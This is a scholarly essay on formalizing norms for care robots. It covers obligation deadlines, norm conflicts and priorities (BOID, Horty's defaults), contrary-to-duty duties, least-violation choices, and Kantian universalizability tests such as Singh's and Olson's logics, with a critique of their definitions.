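None of the norm's entries refers to a goal. The entry $d\_o$ is $o$ for an obligation or $f$ for a prohibition. Finishing the action $a_{con}$ activates the norm, and $a_{sub}$ is the action that the norm requires or forbids. The deadline $dl$ counts from the end of $a_{con}$, and $c$ is the penalty for breaking the norm, for agents that weigh such penalties.

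If $a_{con}$ ends at time $e$, a plan complies with an obligation when it starts $a_{sub}$ at some time $t$ with

$$e \le t < e+dl$$

and otherwise violates it. A plan violates a prohibition when it starts $a_{sub}$ in that window, and otherwise complies. If the plan never includes $a_{con}$, the norm doesn't arise, and if it includes $a_{con}$ twice, there are two windows.

Suppose the care robot must call a nurse within five minutes of confirming a fall. If it starts to confirm the fall at minute 3 and takes one minute, the window runs from minute 4 to minute 9, and a plan to call at minute 8 complies. Shams and colleagues also define a version in which the action must both start and finish in the window. In that version, the same plan violates the obligation if the call takes two minutes.

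For prohibitions, the start-and-finish version is more lenient. It suits the paper's example of blocking a road, where nothing changes until the work is complete. It works badly for a rule against vacuuming for an hour after a resident falls asleep, because a robot that vacuumed from the fifth minute to the sixty-first would comply. Neither version prohibits vacuuming that was already under way when the resident fell asleep.

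### When norms conflict

Norms conflict when an agent can't comply with all of them. Shams and colleagues count two obligations as conflicting if they require incompatible actions during overlapping periods, and an obligation and a prohibition as conflicting if they apply to the same action during overlapping periods. Oren and colleagues consider the different ways of doing a single action, and find a conflict if none of them satisfies every norm and no permission allows an exception. For example, a robot might have to stay within two metres of an unsteady resident and at least three metres from anyone with flu. If the unsteady resident catches flu, the robot has a conflict, unless it also has permission to come closer when it has been disinfected.

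A designer could read these two norms together and miss the conflict, because it arises only when the robot believes that one person is both unsteady and ill. Many conflicts between norms arise only in particular situations. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of someone who ought to be honest and ought to be polite, when honesty would be impolite.

### The order of the rules

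BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and the architecture stores each as a separate set of if-then rules. The program starts with the agent's observations. It searches for rules whose "if" part is already established and whose "then" part contradicts nothing established so far. It applies whichever of these comes first in a fixed order, adds the conclusion, and searches again. The finished set of conclusions is an *extension*.

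Since an early conclusion can block a later rule, which attitude prevails depends on the order. Broersen and colleagues name each order by its letters and treat it as a type of agent. They call an agent realistic if it puts beliefs first, as six of the 24 possible orders do. An agent that puts desires before beliefs is a wishful thinker. Social agents put obligations before desires, and selfish agents do the reverse.

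They illustrate this with a traveller whose secretary has booked him an expensive flight to a conference. In a slightly tidied version, he believes that an expensive flight and a good hotel together cost too much, so he can keep the total down only by staying in a cheap hotel. He intends to go, is obliged to keep the total down if he goes, and wants a good hotel.

| Step | Social agent (BIOD) | Selfish agent (BIDO) |
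|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belief: the flight is expensive | Belief: the flight is expensive |
| 2 | Intention: go to the conference | Intention: go to the conference |
| 3 | Obligation: keep the total down | Desire: stay in a good hotel |
| 4 | Belief: the hotel must be cheap | Belief: the total will be too high |
| 5 | The desire no longer applies | The obligation no longer applies |

A permissibility check has to put obligations before both intentions and desires, and only the orders BOID and BODI do this. The social agent in the table puts obligations before desires but after intentions. In another example from Broersen and colleagues, someone who intends to go to the cinema but is obliged to visit his mother goes to the cinema unless he reconsiders. A care robot of this type that had already planned to vacuum the bedroom at three would go in even if the occupant hadn't consented.

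Even in those orders, beliefs can cancel an obligation. Broersen and colleagues say that a conflict between a belief and an obligation means a violation has occurred. That is reasonable if the robot believes it is already in the room. But if it only predicts that it will go in, the prediction also cancels the rule against going in, so the designer has to keep the robot's predictions about its own choices out of its set of beliefs.

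BOID also applies its rules before the agent has a plan. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) describe the architecture in *BOID* as producing goals that a standard planner can then pursue. The planner might choose forbidden actions to reach an acceptable goal, so the agent still needs a check on the plan.

### Two defaults at the bedroom door

An agent type in BOID determines whether obligations outrank desires, but not which of two obligations takes priority. In *Reasons as Defaults*, the philosopher John Horty uses a logic in which individual rules can have priority over each other.

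The rules are defaults, which hold unless something defeats them. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) explains the original version, from Reiter (1980). An agent may draw a default's conclusion if the default's prerequisite is true and its justifications are consistent with everything the agent accepts. The same defaults can lead to extensions (sets of accepted conclusions) that contradict each other, depending on which default the agent applies first. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans by default are not, he is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. A review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* points out that giving the Quaker default priority leaves only the extension in which he is a pacifist.

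Horty treats the premise of a default as a reason for its conclusion. A theory in his logic is a triple $\langle W, D, <\rangle$, where $W$ is a set of facts, $D$ is a set of defaults, and $\delta < \delta'$ means that $\delta'$ has priority over $\delta$. In a robot, $W$ can contain only what the robot takes to be facts. For the robot at the bedroom door, the theory might be:

- **Facts:** the occupant has not consented, she is in danger, and the robot can help her only by entering.
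- **Privacy default** $\delta_P$: if she has not consented, do not enter.
- **Rescue default** $\delta_R$: if she is in danger, help her.
- **Priority:** $\delta_P < \delta_R$.

A *scenario* is any selection of defaults. Given a scenario, a default is *binding* if it passes three tests. Its premise must follow from the facts and the scenario's conclusions. Its conclusion must not contradict those facts and conclusions. Its conclusion must also be consistent with the facts combined with the conclusion of any higher-priority default whose premise also holds. In a simple case like this one, a scenario is *proper* if it contains all the defaults binding in it and no others. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes a proper scenario as the set an ideal reasoner would choose.

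| Scenario | Binding defaults | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither default | rescue | no |
| Privacy only | none | no |
| Rescue only | rescue | yes |
| Both defaults | none | no |

In the scenario with only the privacy default, the rescue default is not binding because staying out contradicts helping, and the privacy default is not binding because the rescue default outranks it. In the scenario with both defaults, the conclusions contradict each other. The only proper scenario contains the rescue default, so the robot ought to help and therefore ought to enter. If it then hears the remark about the dictionary, "she is in danger" is removed from $W$. The rescue default no longer applies without that premise, so the robot ought to stay out.

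A programmer could instead write the exception into the privacy rule. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) gives a mechanical way to do this, in which the lower-ranked norm applies only if the agent has not established the premise of the higher-ranked one. The privacy rule becomes "if she has not consented, and the robot has not established that she is in danger, do not enter".

The two approaches give different results when the robot can help from the corridor, for example by calling a nurse who is already in the bathroom next door. Helping no longer requires entering, so Horty's two defaults don't conflict, and the robot must both help and stay out. But the rewritten privacy rule stops applying once she is in danger, so it lets the robot enter even though it doesn't need to. The priority order seems better here because it sets privacy aside only when privacy would prevent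 the rescue.

Neither default mentions a purpose, but together they still rule out some bad ones. The robot ought to help the occupant while she is in danger, so the check can reject a plan to go in, take the laundry and leave, since its predicted effects don't include helping her. But the defaults don't distinguish a robot that lifts her into bed for her own sake from one that does so for the sleep data.

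In *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), an obligation is triggered once its condition is proved, but a thud rarely proves that someone has fallen. The designer can address this by adding probability statements to $W$, such as "the chance of danger is at least 1/3".

Priorities can also depend on the situation. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) distinguishes theories with a fixed order of priority from theories in which further reasons set the order. Horty also covers reasons that cancel other reasons without outweighing them. If the robot learns that its microphone is picking up a film from the next room, the thud is no longer a reason to think anyone has fallen, but the robot has no new reason to think she is fine.

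### When no rule has priority

*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) notes that ranking norms may not resolve every conflict. Suppose residents fall in rooms 4 and 5 at once, and the robot can reach only one in time. The duties to help them come from the same rule, so ranking the rules doesn't help. Jahn and colleagues, who build on Horty's logic, leave such instances of the same rule unordered, which gives two proper scenarios, one for each rescue.

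Horty offers two ways to derive what the robot ought to do. On the conflict account, it ought to do whatever follows from at least one proper scenario. It therefore ought to help the resident in room 4 and ought to help the one in room 5, although it can't do both. On the disjunctive account, it ought to do only what follows from every proper scenario, which is to help one or the other. The disjunctive account is more useful for choosing an action, because it allows either rescue and forbids returning to the charger. The conflict account is better for the log, because that account shows that somebody still has to go to the other room.

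Refusing to act would be the worst choice here, because it would leave both residents on the floor. Asking a nurse is worth a few seconds if she might know that one of them takes blood thinners. If she doesn't answer, the robot should go to the nearer room, which leaves one duty unfulfilled instead of two.

Rules that are unranked because nobody has considered them together need different handling. For example, a resident might fall and then shout that nobody may come in, when the home's staff have never decided whether rescue outranks an explicit refusal. If the check allows both options, as Jahn and colleagues' system does in a similar therapy case, the robot may choose between them based on its other goals. It should ask first, starting with the resident. If nobody answers, it needs a fallback that the staff chose in advance. Entering is probably safer, since an unwanted visit is easier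 to put right than an untreated injury.

Broersen and colleagues list several ways to choose between extensions, such as picking one at random or picking the one that overlaps most with the others. They admit that each method has drawbacks, but the agent has to choose an extension.

### Duties that follow a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises only after an agent has broken another duty. Broersen and colleagues discuss an example from Dignum and colleagues in which Al has promised a task to Bob and an incompatible one to Chris. If Al doesn't intend to do Bob's task, he has to tell Bob. He has no such duty while he is still deciding, but the possibility of incurring it should affect his decision. Bob's task may be trivial, while leaving him uninformed would make Al look unreliable. A program that compared only the two promises would not account for the duty to tell Bob,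 so BOID builds complete extensions, including any further duties, before it selects one.

The "or else" in an ADICO norm usually creates a duty for whoever breaks the norm. For example, a passenger without a ticket has to pay a fine, and there may be another norm for passengers who don't pay. According to Winikoff and colleagues, this sequence of norms ends when someone can force the penalty on the violator.

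After a breach, the original duty can disappear from the logic. If the robot has entered by mistake, its entry is a fact in $W$. The privacy default contradicts this fact, so it no longer applies. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* describes a similar device that stops the program from generating an obligation already known to be unsatisfiable. This is sensible when planning the next step, since the robot can't undo its entry. But an engineer who later looked only at the robot's current duties couldn't tell that it had broken one. The program therefore has to record the breach separately and use that record to trigger any further duties, such as reporting the entry.

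A robot that discovers it has entered the occupant's bedroom by mistake commits the least further violation by leaving by the shortest route and reporting the entry. It doesn't need anyone's approval to do this. If it stops, as machines commonly do after an error, it stays in the bedroom, and asking the occupant whether to leave may wake her. A strict check should still reject a plan to enter and then report, because the plan includes the forbidden entry.

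### When every option breaks a rule

A check that requires compliance with every norm may permit no option. Suppose the robot is already with the fallen occupant. It must inform a nurse within five minutes, and it must not leave a fallen resident alone. The network is down, so it can inform a nurse only by fetching one.

| Option | Informs a nurse in time | Keeps her company |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with her | no | yes |
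| Fetch a nurse | yes | no |
| Shut down | no | no |

The check has to assess doing nothing in the same way as any other option, because a robot can break a norm by refusing to act. If the check rejects every plan for the laundry, the robot can safely do nothing, because nobody has a claim to have it collected tonight. Here, doing nothing breaks both norms, because a robot that has shut down cannot keep anyone company.

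Asking can make an action permissible as well as break a tie. If the robot asks "May I leave you for two minutes to get help?" and the occupant agrees, her answer can serve as a permission in Oren and colleagues' sense, so fetching a nurse no longer violates a norm. This works only if she is conscious and the norm is one she can waive. The robot also needs a time limit for the answer, because the five minutes keep running while it waits.

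If she doesn't answer, the robot has to choose the least violation. It is better to compare options by the most important norm each breaks than to count broken norms, because the count depends on how the rules are written. Staying and fetching a nurse each break one norm. If the rule about company were split into two, one against leaving her unobserved and one against leaving her out of reach, fetching a nurse would break two, although the robot would be doing the same thing. If informing a nurse has priority over keeping her company, the robot should go.

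When the norms are equally important, how badly a plan violates them should matter. Leaving the occupant for two minutes is better than leaving her for an hour, and informing a nurse in the sixth minute is much better than not informing one. In Shams and colleagues' definitions, a plan either violates a norm or doesn't, so a call that is one minute late counts the same as no call. The designer has to add a measure of severity.

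### Cases that nobody listed

Jahn and colleagues share the common objection that no list of rules anticipates every case. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further, arguing that morality doesn't depend on general principles at all, because a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it.

In Horty's logic, one can accept Dancy's premise without accepting this conclusion. On most evenings the thud is a reason to go in, but it is no reason when it comes from a film, and the same general defaults cover both cases. This shows that rules can handle reasons that vary by context, but not that anyone can write a complete set of them.

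Two cases can require opposite rankings of the same rules, which complicates the usual reply that nobody has to finish the list because people can amend defeasible rules case by case. Suppose the staff add a default rule that the robot must not enter if a resident tells it to stay out. Then a resident with concussion falls and shouts at the robot to go away. The staff decide it should have gone in, so they rank rescue above refusal. A month later, another resident falls. She is thinking clearly, tells the robot to stay out, and has signed an instruction that no machine may ever lift her. The staff decide the robot should stay out and fetch a nurse, which requires ranking refusal above rescue.

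A fixed priority order can't contain both rankings. The staff can split the refusal default in two, one for refusals by a confused resident and one for refusals backed by a signed instruction, and rank rescue between them. Alternatively, they can let the signed instruction change the order. Either amendment preserves both verdicts, so this case doesn't refute the reply. But the robot now has to recognise confusion and look up documents, and it may not be good at either.

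The contradiction revealed that something was missing, but other gaps give no such warning. In Shams and colleagues' model, an agent may do anything that no norm prohibits. If nobody has written a norm about sending video of a fall to the resident's family, the check will allow it. No conflict will prompt the robot to ask, and the staff can amend the rules only after someone finds out.

If everything not on the list were forbidden, the robot couldn't turn its wheels unless someone had listed that too. A reasonable compromise is to require explicit permission only for actions such as entering a bedroom, touching someone or sending a recording. The staff will still forget to list some permissions, but for those actions the omission will usually cause a delay and a complaint instead of an intrusion. This doesn't help when the staff forget to list an *obligation*, because the robot needs no permission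 to do nothing.

Amendments can also have unintended effects. A list of 40 norms has 780 pairs that might conflict, and one more norm adds another 40, but the person writing it is usually thinking about a single case. Winikoff and colleagues offer some evidence that changes to the program can stay small. To add a rule about concession tickets, they wrote a new tree for that norm, adjusted one link to it, and changed the definition of a passenger, leaving the rest of the program the same. But their example was one short journey with two norms, and they leave a larger system to future work. A developer also still has to work out by hand where each norm affects the agent's plans.

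The staff can catch some of the damage by storing every decided case and rerunning the check on all of them after each amendment. If an old verdict changes, they have to withdraw the amendment or say what makes the old case different. This protects only the cases already on file. That may be good enough in a care home, where similar situations recur and most mistakes lead to a needless visit or a short wait, but it is much less reassuring where a mistake in the first unforeseen case could kill someone.

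## Permissibility when everyone acts on the same principle

A list of rules can't cover cases that its writers never thought of, so some designers have looked for a test that doesn't need a list. The best-known candidate is Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law, published in 1785, which requires people to act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is a principle of action that includes the act, its purpose and, on most accounts, the circumstances. To apply the test, an agent imagines that everyone acts on its maxim and asks whether the act would still achieve its purpose.

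The usual example is someone short of cash who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone short of cash did this, lenders would stop lending, and a false promise would no longer get anyone a loan. The false promise therefore fails the test, which requires some facts about lenders but no specific rule against false promises.

Thomas Powers's *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006) considers how to build this into a computer. According to Lavanya Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), Powers found Kant's ethics attractive for the purpose because computers handle formal rules well. But the machine would need a logic in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, a precise definition of the Formula, and a way to decide which circumstances belong in a maxim.

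The definition is difficult because philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when everyone acts on a bad maxim. On one reading, the act becomes impossible. For example, nobody could make a false promise if the practice of promising had died out. This reading doesn't work for killing, which needs no such practice. If every mother killed her crying children so that she could sleep, killing would still be possible. On Christine Korsgaard's reading, the act would no longer achieve its purpose. The mother might not be alive to sleep, because her own mother might have killed her in infancy. This is a roundabout reason not to kill a child, but the verdict is right. Both logics described below use Korsgaard's reading.

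### Reasons inside the plan

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) developed their test as an alternative to Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's system, which learned a principle from ethicists' verdicts. In one of the Andersons' cases, a patient doesn't want to take a medicine on time, although doing so would make her a little more comfortable. To decide whether to notify an overseer, the system scores each option for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Notifying gets (0, 1, −2) and not notifying gets (0, −1, 2).

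Hooker and Kim object that such scores give the wrong result when enough people benefit. Suppose a company could please ten thousand shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. The score for violating her autonomy would have to be −10,001 to outweigh the shareholders' pleasure. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough, although the company would be doing the same thing to her.

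The test starts from an *action plan*, written $C \Rightarrow A$, meaning "if reasons $C$ apply, do $A$". The reasons must be jointly sufficient for the agent to act, and the agent must regard each as necessary. A shoplifter's reasons might be that he would like a new watch and that he can get away with stealing one. The first is a desire and the second a belief, so checking his plan requires examining both.

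If these reasons justify the theft for him, they justify it for anyone else to whom they apply. An agent $a$ may therefore adopt a plan only if

$$\Diamond P\big(C(a)\wedge A(a)\wedge\forall x\,(C(x)\Rightarrow A(x))\big)$$

Here $P$ means that something is physically possible, and $\Diamond$ means that the agent can rationally believe it. The agent must be able to believe that he could have these reasons and act on them while everyone else with the same reasons did too. The shoplifter can't believe this, because if everyone who wanted a watch and could steal one did so, the shop would lock its watches away and he could no longer get away with it.

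The formula leaves open the factual question of what shops would do, which a learned model could help answer. This model would only have to predict how shopkeepers react to theft, whereas the Andersons' system had to learn what is right from people's opinions. The prediction is still difficult because no shop has ever had customers who all stole whenever they could, so a model trained on real shops would be extrapolating far from its data.

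Hooker and Kim regard the programmer, not the machine, as the moral agent, and they apply the test to the rules the programmer puts into it. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, also argues that a system can be aligned within a Kantian framework without being a moral agent.

They add a second principle, that an agent shouldn't interfere with other people's action plans. Because plans are conditional, the same action can interfere with a plan in one situation and not in another. Suppose a pedestrian plans to cross the road if no car is coming. Someone who grabs her when the road is clear interferes with her plan. Someone who pulls her away from a car she hasn't noticed does not, because she never planned to cross in front of a car. Similarly, if the occupant of the bedroom plans to rest undisturbed unless she falls, a robot that enters after a fall doesn't interfere with her plan.

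### Lies and jokes

Singh gives the purpose its own place. She writes a maxim $M$ as a triple $(C, A, G)$, which means "in circumstances $C$, do act $A$ for goal $G$". Her definitions refer to an agent $s$ and to possible worlds $w$, which are complete ways that things might be:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{will}(M,s) &\equiv \forall w\,\big(C\rightarrow A(s)\big)\\
\text{effective}(M,s) &\equiv \forall w\,\big(\text{will}(M,s)\leftrightarrow G\big)\\
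\text{not universalizable}(M,s) &\equiv \forall w\,\big(\forall p\ \text{will}(M,p)\rightarrow\neg\,\text{effective}(M,s)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

An agent wills a maxim if it does the act whenever the circumstances hold. The maxim is effective if the goal comes about when, and only when, the agent wills the maxim. A maxim is not universalizable if it stops being effective when every person wills it. Singh added one axiom to an existing logic of obligation: a well-formed maxim that isn't universalizable is impermissible. The addition takes about 100 lines in Isabelle, a program that searches for and checks proofs.

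Her main demonstration concerns two people who knowingly utter the same falsehood. The liar's goal requires someone to believe it, while the joker's goal is only to amuse. Singh assumes that if everyone uttered this falsehood, nobody would believe it. Only the liar's goal would then fail, so the system forbids the lie and permits the joke. The argument comes from Korsgaard and illustrates well how a purpose can change the verdict on the same words. However, the system classes some jokes as lies, such as a prank that works only if the victim briefly believes there is no birthday cake.

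By the same reasoning, whether the care robot's maxim passes depends on its goal. Suppose its maxim is to enter when an occupant has fallen and put her to bed, in order to send her sleep data to its maker. If every care robot did this and people knew, families would probably send the robots back and the maker would get no data, so the maxim fails. If the goal is instead to keep the occupant safe, the maxim passes, because the robots can still achieve that goal when they all act this way.

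But suppose a nurse is already helping the occupant, and the robot uses the opportunity to fetch the laundry. If every robot did this, families would probably put up with it and the laundry would still get collected, so the test permits the trip, even though laundry may be a poor reason to enter someone's bedroom. The rewritten bedroom rule, which allows entry only to help, forbids the trip.

### The printed definition of a well-formed maxim

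Singh restricts her axiom to well-formed maxims because she found that it led to contradictions without the restriction. She wants to exclude maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", in which the circumstances already contain the act and the goal. The printed definition is

$$\text{well-formed}(M,s)\equiv\forall w\,\big(\neg(C\rightarrow G)\wedge\neg(C\rightarrow A(s))\big)$$

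This excludes far too much if the arrow is the material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The definition then requires that, in every possible world, the circumstances hold, the goal is unachieved and the agent doesn't do the act. The false promise would be well formed only if, in every world, the borrower was short of cash, didn't get the money and didn't make the promise.

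The requirement has an unfortunate consequence:

1. Willing a maxim means doing the act whenever the circumstances hold. In every world, the circumstances of a well-formed maxim hold and the agent doesn't act, so the agent never wills it.
2. There is therefore no world in which everyone wills it.
3. A material conditional with a false first part is true, so "if everyone wills it, it isn't effective" is true of every well-formed maxim.
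4. No well-formed maxim is universalizable, and the axiom forbids them all.

These steps apply to any maxim, whether it is about telling a joke, rescuing someone or lying.

The paper gives some support for reading the arrow this way. Singh lists it among the ordinary operators of propositional logic. Her printed proof that lying is impermissible cites the axiom, the maxim's form and well-formedness, and the assumption that the circumstances hold. It doesn't cite the definition of a lie or the assumption about trust, though the proof is supposed to depend on both. She also prints a counterexample, generated by the program, in which the circumstances hold, the agent doesn't act and the goal is unachieved. This is weaker evidence because the counterexample contains only one world and would also fit a more lenient definition.

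These problems are in the definitions as printed. The program has them only if the Isabelle source contains the same definitions.

The proof that joking is permissible doesn't use the assumption about trust either, possibly because its other assumptions contradict each other, and a program can prove anything from a contradiction. This is a guess, since the paper defines a joke only in words. But if the program writes "the goal doesn't require belief" with another material conditional, a joke's goal must be achieved in at least one world, while a well-formed maxim's goal is achieved in none.

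A third proof concerns someone who lies to a murderer about where his intended victim is. Korsgaard argues that the murderer is hiding his own intentions, so this is a case of lying to a liar. Singh's system permits the lie, but she acknowledges in a comment that the proof doesn't use the common-sense assumptions, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition.

Singh also ran eight tests of how well a system reflects Kant's ethics. Her system passed all eight, an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the original logic passed none. Two of the tests check whether a system can forbid acts such as false promising and killing. A system that forbids every well-formed maxim would pass both, and none of the eight tests checks whether a system permits something harmless.

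A repair seems possible. The definition could require only that in *some* world the circumstances hold without the act, and that in some world they hold without the goal. An agent would also have to be able to will something in one world and not in another. The definition of effectiveness needs changing too, because it requires that the goal never come about in any other way. Suppose the robot knocks to find out whether the occupant is all right. A nurse might have told it anyway, so knocking isn't "effective", whatever other robots do, and the axiom forbids it. Effectiveness should require only that the act achieve the goal.

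### Karli's false promise

Olson's April 2026 logic, FULL (Formula of the Universal Law Logic), uses causes instead of Singh's two-way condition. To test a maxim, the agent imagines a world in which she acts on it and the universal law also holds. The maxim is impermissible if this leads to a contradiction and permissible otherwise. In the running example, Karli wants money to travel and is thinking of making Jan a false promise to repay it. The universal law in this case is that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone.

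The proof uses three rules about agents:

- **R2:** an agent who wills something does not will its opposite.
- **R3:** an agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it.
- **R6:** if an agent does an act for a purpose, the act causes that purpose to come about.

It also uses three facts about the world:

- **B1:** someone other than Karli wants travel money.
- **B2:** a promise to repay gets someone money only if the other person believes it.
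- **B3:** people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof then goes like this:

1. Karli wills the universal law. Someone else wants travel money (B1), so in the imagined world someone makes a false promise.
2. Nobody in that world believes promises to repay (B3).
3. Promising therefore doesn't get anyone money, and Karli's promise to Jan won't get her any (B2).
4. Karli wills everything that follows from what she wills (R3), so she wills that her promise doesn't get her the money.
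5. She also wills her own maxim. This implies that her promise *does* get her the money (R6), so she wills that too (R3).
6. She can't will both (R2). The maxim is impermissible.

The proof uses the universal law only in the first step, to derive one false promise, but Karli's maxim already contains one. By R5, another of FULL's rules, doing an act for a purpose involves doing the act and willing the purpose, so making Jan a false promise for money involves making Jan a false promise. Steps 2 to 6 then follow as before, without the universal law or B1. Given B3, false promising therefore defeats itself even when only one person does it, so the proof doesn't show that it defeats itself because everyone does it.

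B3 also causes problems for honest borrowers. Suppose the system's facts include a false promise that Bob once made to Ann. By B3, nobody believes any promise to repay, so by B2 an honest promise can't get Karli money either. If Karli plans to borrow from Jan and repay her, her maxim still implies that her promise will work. The same contradiction follows, so FULL would forbid honest borrowing because of Bob's false promise. In reality, banks continue to lend even though plenty of people break promises.

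Olson credits Powers with noticing the general difficulty. A practice such as promising can survive occasional breaches, but a logic with only the quantifiers "all" and "some" can't express this. The proposed remedy is to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few".

The universal law would then affect the result. Suppose lenders believe promises as long as most of them are honest, and a hundred people in Karli's town promise to repay a loan this year. Her false promise alone doesn't stop lenders from believing promises. If sixty of the hundred want travel money, the universal law makes sixty promises false, lenders stop believing promises, and her maxim fails the test. But if only five want travel money, lenders still believe promises and the test permits her to deceive Jan. It seems wrong for this to depend on how many of her neighbours want travel money.

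Olson's other two proofs do need the universal law. In one, Karli murders Jan, her rival for a job, in order to get the job and keep it securely. This works only if nobody murders Karli. Her own act doesn't threaten her, but someone else wants the job too, and under the universal law that person murders her. In the other, Karli never helps anyone, in order to have time for leisure. Under the universal law nobody helps Karli, and since nobody can live without help, she isn't alive to want leisure.

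Kantians distinguish these two kinds of failure. The murder maxim defeats its own purpose, which gives Karli a strict duty not to murder. The unhelpful maxim defeats something that any agent needs in order to will anything, which gives her a looser duty to help sometimes. A permissibility check can apply the strict duty to a single action, but a robot that refuses one request for help hasn't broken the looser duty, so someone would have to check its record over weeks. The formal version of the looser duty is also rather odd, because FULL defines obligations for a purpose, so Karli must help someone in order to have leisure time.

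Olson claims that FULL needs no built-in moral intuitions if it has enough background knowledge. FULL permits a maxim if no contradiction follows, so if its background knowledge leaves out how false promises affect trust, it will permit Karli's. A designer who uses the test therefore has to supply every relevant fact, though they no longer have to foresee every rule. This is still some progress, since people can check a claim about lenders more easily than they can settle a moral disagreement.

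### "When my name is John Doe"

Singh includes circumstances in a maxim, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, and this exposes her test to the *tailoring objection*. A man could adopt the maxim of lying for money whenever he is called John Doe. Few people are called John Doe, so if all of them lied for money, other people would still trust each other, the lies would work, and the maxim would pass. An agent could make almost any action pass by adding enough irrelevant detail to its maxim. Singh accepts this as a limitation and suggests that future work find ways to identify morally relevant circumstances.

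Olson leaves circumstances out of the maxim because of this problem, but agrees that context matters and plans to find a safe way to include it. Without circumstances, the robot's maxim at the bedroom door is "enter her room so that she is safe". Everyone in a care home always wants the residents to be safe, so under the universal law people would enter bedrooms day and night. If residents responded by wedging their doors shut, entering would no longer keep anyone safe, and the test would forbid the rescue. If the maxim included "when she has fallen", people would enter only after falls, and the rescue would pass.

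Another approach restricts the form of the maxim. Diekmann's (2023) German introduction to mathematical modelling, *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, builds a version of Kant's test in Isabelle. The part called *Theory SchleierNichtwissen* bases its definition of a well-formed maxim on John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Someone behind the veil doesn't know whether he is John Doe, so he has no reason to favour a rule that benefits John Doe. Banning names would not be enough, because a condition such as "when I have a red bicycle and a twin in Leeds" might fit only one person.

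Hooker and Kim require an action plan to be as general as it can be while still describing the agent's reasoning. In their example, an ambulance driver who is late to meet his boss uses his siren to get through heavy traffic. The plan "use the siren when I am late for my boss, the traffic is heavy and I can get away with it" would pass, because those circumstances are rare. But if he would also use the siren when late to collect his children, his real reason is that he needs to be on time. If every ambulance driver used the siren for that reason, the city would crack down and he could no longer get away with it, so the more general plan, which is the one Hooker and Kim require, fails.

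The same rule can prevent needless prohibitions. Suppose a robot vacuums the corridor at three because the corridor is empty then. If every robot did this, the corridor would be full, so the plan seems to fail. But if the robot would vacuum at any quiet time, its real plan is to start when the corridor is empty. Every robot could follow that plan, since the others would wait once the first had started.

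As with goals, engineers can find out which circumstances belong in a robot's maxim by changing them one at a time. If they rename the robot and it still tells the lie, its name wasn't one of its reasons for lying, and they should remove the name from the maxim before applying the test.

This doesn't catch a programmer who makes the lie actually depend on the name. If the plan runs only when the robot is called John Doe, renaming the robot stops the lie, so the name stays in the maxim. Hooker and Kim's view that the programmer is the moral agent suggests an answer. She added the name to get a lie past the check. If every programmer did this, nobody would trust a robot for passing the check, and she would gain nothing from the trick. An auditor who knows why she added the condition can use this argument, but the check inside the robot can't, because it has access only to the condition.

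The rule also doesn't deal with people whose reasons really are narrow. An ambulance driver who would misuse his siren only for his boss passes, because he has no more general plan to test. A colleague who misuses it for every important appointment fails. The first driver does less harm, but he still shouldn't use the siren this way.

Someone also has to write the maxim, which raises the same problem as choosing a description for an action. Singh describes a military drone about to bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. Its maxim should mention the hospital, but nothing in her logic ensures that it does. She suggests that a learned model might eventually formulate the maxims. For a care robot, a designer could instead limit the circumstances in a maxim to a fixed vocabulary, such as whether the occupant has consented, whether she is in danger and whether anyone else is with her. The vocabulary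 wouldn't include the robot's name. People would have to write and maintain it, but it would probably be shorter than a list of rules, since the same few facts can appear in many maxims.

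## When the check runs and what can be proved about it

Someone has to decide when a robot checks permissibility, whether it uses a list of rules or a test of its maxim. It can run the check when it adopts a goal, when it chooses a plan, or just before each action. Engineers can also examine the program before switching the robot on to find out whether it could ever break a rule.

| When | What the check can stop | What gets past it | Cost |
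|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a goal | the goal of collecting sleep data | a forbidden way of reaching a good goal | a quick test, seldom run |
| Choosing a plan | a forbidden sequence, or a predicted injury | changes after the choice | predicting the results of each plan |
| Before each action | an entry that was allowed a moment ago | harm spread over several steps | constant testing, and half-finished plans |
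| At design time | a fault in the program, before it affects a resident | anything missing from the model | building the model, and a new run after every change |

Checking goals takes little computation because the robot adopts them far less often than it moves. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes NBDI as a BDI architecture in which agents select only desires that comply with the norms they have adopted. Winikoff and colleagues disagree, and list NBDI among the architectures that allow an agent to break a norm. But a goal check can't enforce the bedroom rule, because "the occupant is safe" is an acceptable goal whether the robot goes in or calls through the door.

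A plan check can enforce it, but not if the robot hears the remark about the dictionary after committing to "go in".

A check before each action runs late enough to take that remark into account, but it can also interrupt the robot at a bad moment. Suppose the robot has lifted the occupant half a metre off the floor when she tells it to leave her alone. A rule against handling residents who refuse now forbids the rest of the lift. If the check can only block actions, the robot is left holding her in the air. It needs an approved way to abandon the plan, such as lowering her slowly, and the plan check should confirm that there is one before the robot starts.

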